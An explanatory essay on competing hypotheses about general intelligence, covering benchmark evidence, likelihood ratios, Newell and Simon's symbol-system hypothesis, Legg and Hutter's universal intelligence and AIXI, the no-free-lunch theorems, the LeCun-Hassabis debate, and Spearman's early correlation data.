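# Hypotheses about AI and general intelligence: how competing claims about what intelligence is can be tested

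## The competing hypotheses and what each one predicts

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century. Computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s, and around 2000 many of them began to call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers in both fields have not agreed on what it is. Some think it is a single capacity, while others think it is a loose collection of abilities. They also disagree about whether a machine can acquire it by learning from data. These positions are scientific hypotheses, or can become so once someone says what each rules out.

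Chess provides an early example of such a claim failing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's specialised chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records. It used brute force, simulating millions of possible plays every second and picking the best outcome, according to the magazine Distillations. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not learn, abstract or answer the question "What is checkmate?"

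TechTalks' *The science of (artificial) intelligence*, an essay critical of current AI research, treats the episode as a case of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring that a system has a capacity because it behaves as a system with that capacity would. This is not quite right, because Hofstadter's premise was that only general intelligence could win, and a win does imply general intelligence if that premise is true. The premise was false, and nobody had ruled out another way of winning. Many arguments about AI scores have the same weakness. How strongly a success supports the claim that a system has general intelligence depends on how likely that success would have been without it.

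### How language models learn and how researchers test them

Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models. These are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by weighted links. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until inputs lead to the right outputs. The basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training text usually runs to trillions of tokens (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Models trained this way can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their input text, which researchers call in-context learning.

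Developers usually add a stage of training by reward. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A skill that a model gains from this stage is therefore poor evidence that prediction alone could have produced it.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A persistent weakness of benchmarks is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test problems or close copies of them, so that its score may reflect recall. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related complaint in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that popular tests such as the bar exam do not show whether a system is regurgitating its training data or learning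 flexibly. A person's good result on such an exam is some evidence of what else that person can do, but Mitchell doubts that the same is true of machines.

### One capacity or many

The common-capacity hypothesis is that one underlying ability causes success on many different tasks. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this position intelligence realism and counts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, among those who hold it. The usual evidence for it in humans is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g.

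The separate-abilities hypothesis, or pluralism, treats intelligence as a collection of distinct abilities that need not improve together. In Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in nature. She argues that abilities can trade off against each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but the same rapid change makes them bad at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, improving one ability will sometimes make another worse. This prediction is stronger than the claim that abilities are independent, and easier to disprove.

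### What a high score measures

A separate dispute is about what produces a good score. It may come from general procedures, which also work on problems unlike those in training. The stored-skill hypothesis is that it comes mainly from patterns learned on similar problems, in which case performance should fail on new kinds of problems.

TechTalks disputes a claim that language models contain a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict and plan. It argues that the models rely on stored patterns instead. Researchers had found that the internal states of one family of models encode where places are. The essay replies that the web already holds this information in plain text, and reports that a search for the distance from Kalamazoo to Omaha returned 4,920,000 pages. This is a fair rival explanation, but it shows only that stored text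 could account for the result, not that it does. To be testable, the objection has to predict something, for instance that the model's geography fails for pairs of places whose distance no page mentions.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, holds the learning-efficiency view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of how many it already has. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that a group including LeCun mapped AGI definitions with learning on one axis and doing on the other, with Chollet's definition firmly at the learning end.

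This hypothesis is easy to confuse with the stored-skill hypothesis, but they differ because a model might have general procedures for using language and still have learned them inefficiently. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people acquire language from 10 to 100 million words, orders of magnitude fewer than the trillions a model gets, and add that models trained on human-sized quantities do noticeably worse. Under Chollet's definition, that gap counts against the models' intelligence. Someone who cares only about what a finished system can do would see it as a difference in the resources needed for training.

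### Whether data is enough

The prediction-at-scale hypothesis holds that training a large general-purpose network to predict enough data is sufficient for general intelligence. Few people endorse it in this simple form. TechTalks reconstructs something close to it from public statements by Peter Norvig and Geoffrey Hinton, listing assumptions such as "language is enough" and "scale is enough", but this is an opponent's reconstruction and deserves some caution. People who reject the hypothesis are easier to name. At Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis leads the development of Google's Gemini models, so a lack of involvement with the technology can't explain his view.

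The built-in-structure hypothesis holds that general intelligence needs concepts or mechanisms supplied before learning. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to track objects and look for causes, and Griffiths and colleagues describe research that concluded that machines, too, need strong initial biases towards logic, geometry or physics to match people. They are no longer convinced, because a network that has already trained on a lot of text brings useful biases to a new task, and it learned those biases. So the hypothesis has to be about what a learner needs before any training, since the strong biases a good learner has when it is tested could be either built in or learned.

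According to the embodiment hypothesis, general intelligence needs a body, or at least needs to perceive and act in a world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1979 that AI systems could not have genuine intelligence because they had no body. Some pluralists hold the related view that goals and meanings are inseparable from a particular kind of body in a particular environment.

Any answer to one of these questions is compatible with any answer to the others. For example, a researcher could believe that intelligence is a single common capacity and that no machine will acquire it without built-in structure, or that it consists of separate abilities and that prediction will produce all of them. Each hypothesis in the table includes a claim that an experiment could contradict.

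| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common-capacity | Training on one task also lifts scores on quite unlike tasks; a system's results in some fields forecast its results in others | Gains stay with the trained task, and results in one field forecast little elsewhere |
| Separate-abilities | Profiles are uneven, and one ability can improve while others stand still or decline | Broad gains on tasks that share neither content nor training data with the task trained |
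| Stored-skill | Scores drop sharply on problems that are new in form but no harder for people | Scores hold on problems written after training ended and unlike anything in the data |
| Learning-efficiency | Systems with equal skill on familiar tasks differ widely in how much practice an unfamiliar task costs them | Existing skill forecasts learning speed so well that a separate measure adds nothing |
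| Prediction-at-scale | Weaknesses disappear as the network and its data grow, with no special mechanism added | Weaknesses persist through large increases and go away only when designers add a mechanism |
| Built-in-structure | Networks that start without the required concepts stall on some abilities, whatever the data | A network that starts without them reaches the full range by learning |
| Embodiment | Systems that have never acted in a world fail at some kinds of understanding, however much they read | A system trained only on recorded data matches embodied learners, physical reasoning included |

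Some hypotheses in the table are harder to refute than others. Defenders of prediction at scale can always attribute a failure to too little data, and defenders of built-in structure can credit a network's success to some structure in its design. These two hypotheses are testable only if their defenders specify in advance how much data or which structure is needed.

### How strongly a result separates two hypotheses

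Probability theory gives an exact account of what went wrong with the chess argument. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and some result. The odds on A against B after seeing the result are

odds after = odds before × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the result affects the comparison between A and B only through this ratio. Suppose A predicts the result with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. The ratio is 1.125, so a person who started at 50% for A ends at about 53%. If B had given the result a probability of only 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the same person would end at 90%. A's prediction is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from B's prediction, which people tend to leave out when they announce a success.

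Weak results add up slowly. It takes about 19 independent results with a ratio of 1.125 each to match a single result with a ratio of 9, and 19 benchmarks run on the same few models are far from independent. A weak test can also be more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If the predicted result does not appear, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, the person who began at 50% confidence in A drops to 33%.

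Hofstadter in effect put the probability that a program without general intelligence could become chess champion near zero, so a win would have been nearly conclusive evidence of general intelligence. Once engineers had shown that fast search could win at that level, that probability was high and the likelihood ratio fell to about 1.

Benchmark scores also do little to distinguish the hypotheses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so models that rank high on one tend to rank high on the rest. The common-capacity hypothesis predicts this, but the separate-abilities hypothesis predicts it almost as strongly if the developers with the most money and data work on every ability at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses whether the shared dimension is "deep, or contingent". Nobody has measured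 how probable the correlation is under each hypothesis, though 0.9 for common capacity and 0.8 for separate abilities look like reasonable guesses. An experiment that trained one ability alone and then tested the others would distinguish the hypotheses far better, because they predict different results.

### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

Experiments cannot settle some of these disputes. A rough way to spot them is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted every result, past and future.

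The philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that scholars who attacked one another's definitions of "probability" were defining two different things: the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's approach to six rival definitions of intelligence, including IQ, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Under this approach, a definition can be more or less satisfactory for scientific use, but calling it true or false makes little sense.

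Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Chollet's definition and one based on the psychology of human abilities did not. One person did the scoring, without an independent check, and the systems have changed since. Even if the scores are wrong, the choice of definition can still change the answer, because the definitions measure different quantities.

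LeCun has dismissed general intelligence as nonsense, and Hassabis replied that he was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but still called brains extremely general. Much of their disagreement is over how broad intelligence must be to count as general. They gave the same answer at Davos to the factual question of whether language models lead to human-level intelligence.

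Oldenburg and colleagues give the fullest account of this disagreement among AI researchers. In their account, realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that different systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes that have no common measure and make sense only in their own settings, so it is a mistake to rank a person against an octopus or a language model. Researchers seldom state these commitments, and many hold a mixture.

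Realists and pluralists interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. As models get larger and are trained on more data, they improve along smooth curves known as scaling laws. Realists see this as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see it as success at optimising for tests that people chose. When a team at Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, it described the model's weakness in planning as a missing component that engineers could supply. Pluralists see such weaknesses as signs of a deep mismatch between statistical pattern-matching and human thought. Mitchell had argued two years earlier that narrow successes do not necessarily lead to general intelligence, borrowing the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

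Oldenburg and colleagues call some of these disagreements empirical, meaning that more data could resolve them, and others paradigmatic. One paradigmatic disagreement, which more data about ants would not resolve, concerns how to describe navigation in desert ants. An ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, by different means. A pluralist says that the ant has no such problem and that "path planning" is a description imposed by human observers.

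Many of the other disagreements look easier to test than the language of paradigms suggests. When a skill appears suddenly in larger models, realists see a real leap, and critics see an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. Anyone can rescore the answers with partial credit and see whether the leap remains. The two sides can also test their disagreement over GPT-4's weaknesses by predicting which ones more training will remove. The pluralist refusal to compare systems at all is harder to test, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The claim that abilities can rise separately is testable and does not depend on that refusal.

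### An early law of intelligence and its trouble with neural networks

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, were the first to offer a claim of this sort as an empirical law. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976, Newell and Simon (1975) set out the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that one kind of mechanism, a physical symbol system, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can combine with others into expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process that the system then carries out. Ordinary programmable computers come very close to meeting this definition.

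Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They compared this hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and said it could be false. "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They used "general intelligence" to mean the scope of intelligence seen in human action, with behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings.

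Their evidence for sufficiency was a growing number of working programs that solved puzzles, scheduled resources, handled some language and played chess at the level of serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems. Experimenters wrote programs to follow the same steps, then compared the programs' behaviour with the people's. They also cited the lack of competing hypotheses, because neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

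This evidence was weaker than it looked. A program that schedules deliveries is nearly as probable if symbol systems are limited to well below human scope as if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The sufficiency claim is also very hard to refute, because a failed program always leaves other ways of organising the system. The necessity claim is easier to refute, since one counterexample would disprove it, but the absence of rivals could support it only until one appeared.

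Neural networks are the obvious candidate for a counterexample to the claim that general intelligent action requires a symbol system. In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, Rosenbloom (2023) accepts that they now handle many problems of intelligent action better than classical symbolic programs, and that this could overturn the claim. He responds by redefining a symbol as an atom, something indivisible and distinct from other atoms, which need not stand for anything and may carry a number. A unit in a neural network, with its activation level, then qualifies as a "hybrid" symbol, and the networks' successes support an amended hypothesis that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

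The amendment keeps the word "symbol" but considerably weakens the claim. It defines a symbol so thinly that it is hard to describe a digital machine that wouldn't qualify, so it is almost certain in advance that any intelligent machine will count as a hybrid symbol system. Newell and Simon had complained that rival psychological theories were so vague that their own theory could absorb them. The amended hypothesis absorbs its rivals by loosening its own definition of a symbol.

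Griffiths and colleagues challenge the evidence rather than the definition. Defenders of symbols had long argued that people can recombine familiar ideas and produce new sentences, and that ordinary neural networks could not. Now these networks can, to a large extent. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Small changes of wording or spelling can still cause models to make errors that seem unsystematic, though people are not perfectly systematic either. Behaviour of this kind is therefore now only weak evidence for symbolic machinery.

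That does not disprove the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system. The networks learned from language and computer code, which are products of symbol systems, and training may have led them to implement one internally. Griffiths and colleagues expect the mechanism to fall somewhere between a symbol system and one with no symbols at all. Newell and Simon worded their hypothesis as a claim about mechanism, so even a machine with the full scope of human action would refute it only if researchers examined how the machine worked and found no symbols.

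## Mathematical arguments about how general a learner can be

A proof can sometimes rule out a claim about general intelligence without building or testing a machine. But every proof about general learners has to specify which problems a learner might face and how much each one counts. Much of the argument over what the proofs mean comes from disagreement about those choices, even among people who accept each other's mathematics.

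### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make the choice openly. They turn their definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. The agent, π, is any rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on the interaction so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The rewards define the goal, so chess is an environment that gives a reward for winning.

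K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Under their weights, agents that expect 10 score higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

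Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program scores higher by keeping a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation and acting at random a tenth of the time. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score, but they suggest that a person's score may not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

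Oldenburg and colleagues count Legg and Hutter among the realists, but Legg and Hutter's formula does not require a common capacity. An agent made of a thousand separate programs, each for one environment, would get whatever score their rewards added up to. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) formally separate generality from realism. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is Legg and Hutter's sum with the weights left unspecified. Realism adds the assumption that a hidden property of the model produces its performance on every task, and they argue that evaluation does not need this assumption.

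They are right about scoring, since an average is the same whatever produced it. But if the hidden property exists, we can use results on some tasks to predict results on tasks that nobody has run yet. Dhar and colleagues also point out that of two systems with equal averages, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially weights each one by its simplicity. At each step, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted the latest observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then works out the rewards that might follow each possible action under every hypothesis, assuming it keeps choosing well, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Because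 Υ uses the same starting weights, no agent can score higher.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. A program can approximate some uncomputable quantities by improving its guess indefinitely, but Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can approximate AIXI this way.

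One reason is that two actions can be equally good. Either will do, but establishing that they are exactly equal can take an infinite amount of calculation. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. With this change and a repair to the definition of future reward, Leike and Hutter get a version that a program can approach, although nobody watching the program would know when it was close.

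AIXI is an ideal to compare real systems with, but its mathematical definition is no evidence that anyone can build something similar. How close a practical system can come is an engineering question.

### The choice of reference machine

The more damaging problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. One machine can simulate another using a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most that length. This matters little for pure prediction, because it adds only a constant number of errors. Legg and Hutter admitted that switching machines could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

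Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, one can design a reference machine on which a very short program describes an environment with a trap. The environment behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but the first time it does anything else, all reward stops for ever. An AIXI that uses this machine gives the trap a large weight. It will do nothing as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing nothing, and so never makes the observation that would show there was no trap. A predictor with bad starting weights doesn't get stuck like this, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts.

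On the original machine's measure, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores near 0, while the best agents score near 1. Every computable agent, including the one that does nothing, scores close to the highest possible value under some choice of machine.

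These machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter say. Their result does not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person or Deep Blue is rated more intelligent. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One proposal requires that a standard machine can imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then the standard machine has to be chosen too.

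This means the formula cannot give a single ranking of all agents that holds for every reference machine. A realist who wants a single scale of intelligence has to justify the weights on other grounds. Only test results can show whether rankings of real systems stay much the same under different reasonable weights.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple problems. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, cover the case where every possible problem counts equally.

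Suppose a rule labels each of three points, A, B and C, with 0 or 1. There are eight possible rules. A learner finds out that A and B are both labeled 1. Two of the eight rules fit, one that labels C 1 and one that labels it 0. If all eight rules were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so any guess about C has a 50% chance of being right, the same as before the learner saw the labels of A and B.

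Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count every case for someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, if a learner is any rule for turning the past into a prediction. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Every learner's average error is therefore one half, whether it expects the past to continue, expects the opposite, or ignores the past.

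Wolpert's theorem extends this to classifying any finite set of things after seeing some of them. It counts errors only on the things the learner has not seen, since a learner could get the others right from memory. Wolpert and Macready proved the matching result for search, that no method of looking for a function's highest point beats any other when averaged over all possible functions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares counting errors only on unseen things to considering only search methods that never try the same point twice.

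The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does better than guessing on average over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from them that any procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. They reject Wolpert's stronger reading, that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Treating all histories as equally likely means assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and unsurprisingly, nothing can learn under that assumption.

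Real problems don't seem to come from such a distribution. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use compression to argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A string of random bits almost never has a short description. The probability that some program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k), which for k = 20 is less than one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and on photographs, then used the networks to compress the correct labels, counting the size of the network as part of the result. For most of the tables and for two standard photograph collections, the result was much smaller than a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were drawn at random.

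A general learner would gain little from the structure in one dataset if every field had a different kind. Goldblum and colleagues therefore took tables from unrelated fields, such as airline delays and click prediction, and turned them into images with one pixel for each column. They trained convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, on these images. The networks learned from the tables even though the tables have no spatial layout to exploit. The solutions they found were simple enough to guarantee most of the networks' accuracy on new cases.

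They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences. It was far more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Untrained language models with random weights also had the bias, so it does not have to come from the training data.

This makes the no-free-lunch theorems a poor argument for the built-in-structure hypothesis. A learner needs some bias before it sees data, but an untrained network already has one. Defenders of built-in structure need the stronger claim that a bias toward simple patterns is too weak, and that a learner must also start with something like the concept of an object. None of these theorems establishes how strong the bias has to be. The results also don't show whether learning one field makes a system better at another. Goldblum and colleagues show that one type of model can learn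 many different things, but it could learn each one separately, without any of them helping it learn the others.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Much of this mathematics came up in a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. He argued that people think they are general because they can only think of problems they can grasp. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as adding that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" and that there are mathematical arguments for this. He also pointed to chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

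After Hassabis objected on X, LeCun replied there with a counting argument. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. If each carries one bit, a yes-or-no visual task is a function that assigns an answer to every pattern of a million bits. There are about 10^301,030 such patterns, so there are about 2^(10^301,030) possible functions. A brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons. If each stores 32 bits, the brain holds 3.2 × 10^15 bits and can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

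LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but the same conclusion holds for any machine anyone could build, so his count can't distinguish narrow systems from broad ones. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, it also gives functions with no pattern the same weight as any others. The number of functions that programs shorter than 3.2 × 10^15 bits can compute is no greater than the number LeCun allows the brain. His count is therefore compatible with a brain that could learn all of these functions, though it gives no reason to believe that brains can.

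Hassabis conceded that finite systems must specialise, citing the no free lunch theorem, but argued that an architecture can be general in principle. The Decoder quotes him as writing that a general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. For any learner that is itself a computer program, there is a computable sequence of bits that it always predicts wrongly. A program can produce the sequence by running the learner, checking which bit it predicts next, and outputting the other one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. A universal Turing machine can run any program it is given, but so can a cheap laptop with unlimited storage, and nobody would call the laptop generally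 intelligent for that reason. Hassabis's better evidence is that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, went on to invent chess, modern science and the Boeing 747.

Neither argument shows how broad human learning is. LeCun's rules out a universal learner, and Hassabis had already conceded that practical systems cannot be universal. The range between the narrowest specialist and a universal learner is enormous, and finding a system's place in it requires giving the system new things to learn.

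LeCun's proposal depends on the same measurement. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, recommends giving up AGI as a goal and aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in skills that people lack. Such a system would be extremely general in Hassabis's sense, although the paper presents the proposal as a case for specialisation. LeCun's view that such learning requires video and action is a separate claim, which experiments can test.

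### Is it intractable to learn human-like behaviour?

Another kind of argument is that a suitable program may exist, but nobody could find it in time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that producing human-like intelligence by machine learning is computationally intractable. A problem is usually called tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Otherwise, as the problem gets larger, the time needed soon exceeds the time physically available.

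1. Describe human behaviour as a probability distribution over pairs, where each pair consists of a situation and something a person might do in it.
2. Imagine an engineer who can draw examples from this distribution at will and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, below a fixed size, that behaves in a human-like way at least slightly more often than random choice would.
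3. Take a second problem, which computer scientists have already shown to be very hard. Strings of bits carry labels, 0 or 1. Either some program below a fixed size gets every label right, or no such program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which.
4. Suppose the engineer had a fast method. Someone could feed it the labelled strings in place of situations and behaviours, and then try out the program it returned on fresh strings. If that program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does. The fast method would have solved the hard problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, so there is no fast method.

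Van Rooij and colleagues assume the engineer has far better conditions than any real company does, which makes their result look very strong. They conclude that systems built with such methods in the foreseeable future will be decoys at best, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

The weak point is step 4. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The labelled strings in the hard problem can come from almost any distribution, including those that are hardest to learn from, and the argument works only if the engineer's method has to handle all of them. But she only needs it to handle human behaviour, which is one particular distribution and may have a lot of structure that a learner can use. Guerzhoy sees two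 obstacles to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the inductive biases of particular learning systems.

The objection seems decisive to me only in one direction, and a substitution makes it plain why.

The proof doesn't use any facts about people. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "cat or no cat", the same four steps would show that learning to recognise cats is intractable, but neural networks have been learning to do this for years. The proof therefore fails, though this doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn.

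The argument still rules out a fast learning method guaranteed to work on every distribution that some short program could fit. How much data and computation human-like behaviour takes is an empirical question, and defenders of prediction at scale still have to show that the amount is feasible.

### World models in agents that can reach many goals

The arguments so far concern what learners cannot do, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concerns what a sufficiently general agent must have. It proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals in an environment, its choices contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model of that environment.

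The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences of things to bring about, up to some maximum number of steps, and they include goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best chance any agent could have.

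To see how the reconstruction works, suppose that pressing a button turns on a light with some unknown probability. The agent's first action picks either "at most k" or "more than k", and it then presses the button 1,000 times. It achieves its goal if the number of times the light comes on matches its pick. A competent agent will pick "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 300, the probability must be about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full table of how the environment works, without anyone looking inside the agent.

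Longer goals give a more accurate table of probabilities, and the maximum error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee is weaker for agents that fail more often. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that can only pursue one-step goals.

The theorem makes the dispute over world models testable. TechTalks, for example, argued that language models rely on stored patterns instead of a world model. If the theorem's assumptions hold, anyone who makes this claim about a system should expect that system to fail at some long goals, because stored patterns rich enough to guarantee success at all of them would amount to a world model.

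The theorem covers less than the paper's title might suggest. Its assumptions fit small test environments much better than ordinary life, because people and chatbots see only a small part of their surroundings, and those surroundings change. The theorem also shows only that an observer can extract a model from the agent's choices. The agent might not store that model in any recognisable place or use it to plan, which is why researchers also search inside trained networks. Finally, the theorem applies to one environment at a time, so an agent could meet its conditions perfectly in one environment and be useless in another.

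## Evidence from intelligence testing in people and animals

Mathematics can't settle whether abilities go together in real minds, but psychologists have collected data on this for more than a century. Almost everywhere they have looked, those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern known as the positive manifold. Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern, though hardly anyone disputes that it exists.

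### Spearman's finding

The British psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. He obtained boys' ranks in four subjects and in musical talent at a preparatory school, and he tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For each pair of measures he calculated a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
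|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, even the one between mathematics and telling notes apart. Spearman also noticed that the numbers nearly always decrease from left to right and from top to bottom, as they would if the measures all depended on one shared ability. If the measures have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of how strongly each depends on that ability, so one row of the table should be a fixed multiple of another. The Classics figures for English, mathematics, pitch and music are between 1.02 and 1.16 times the French ones. This is a good fit, although the main correlation in this group comes from only 22 boys.

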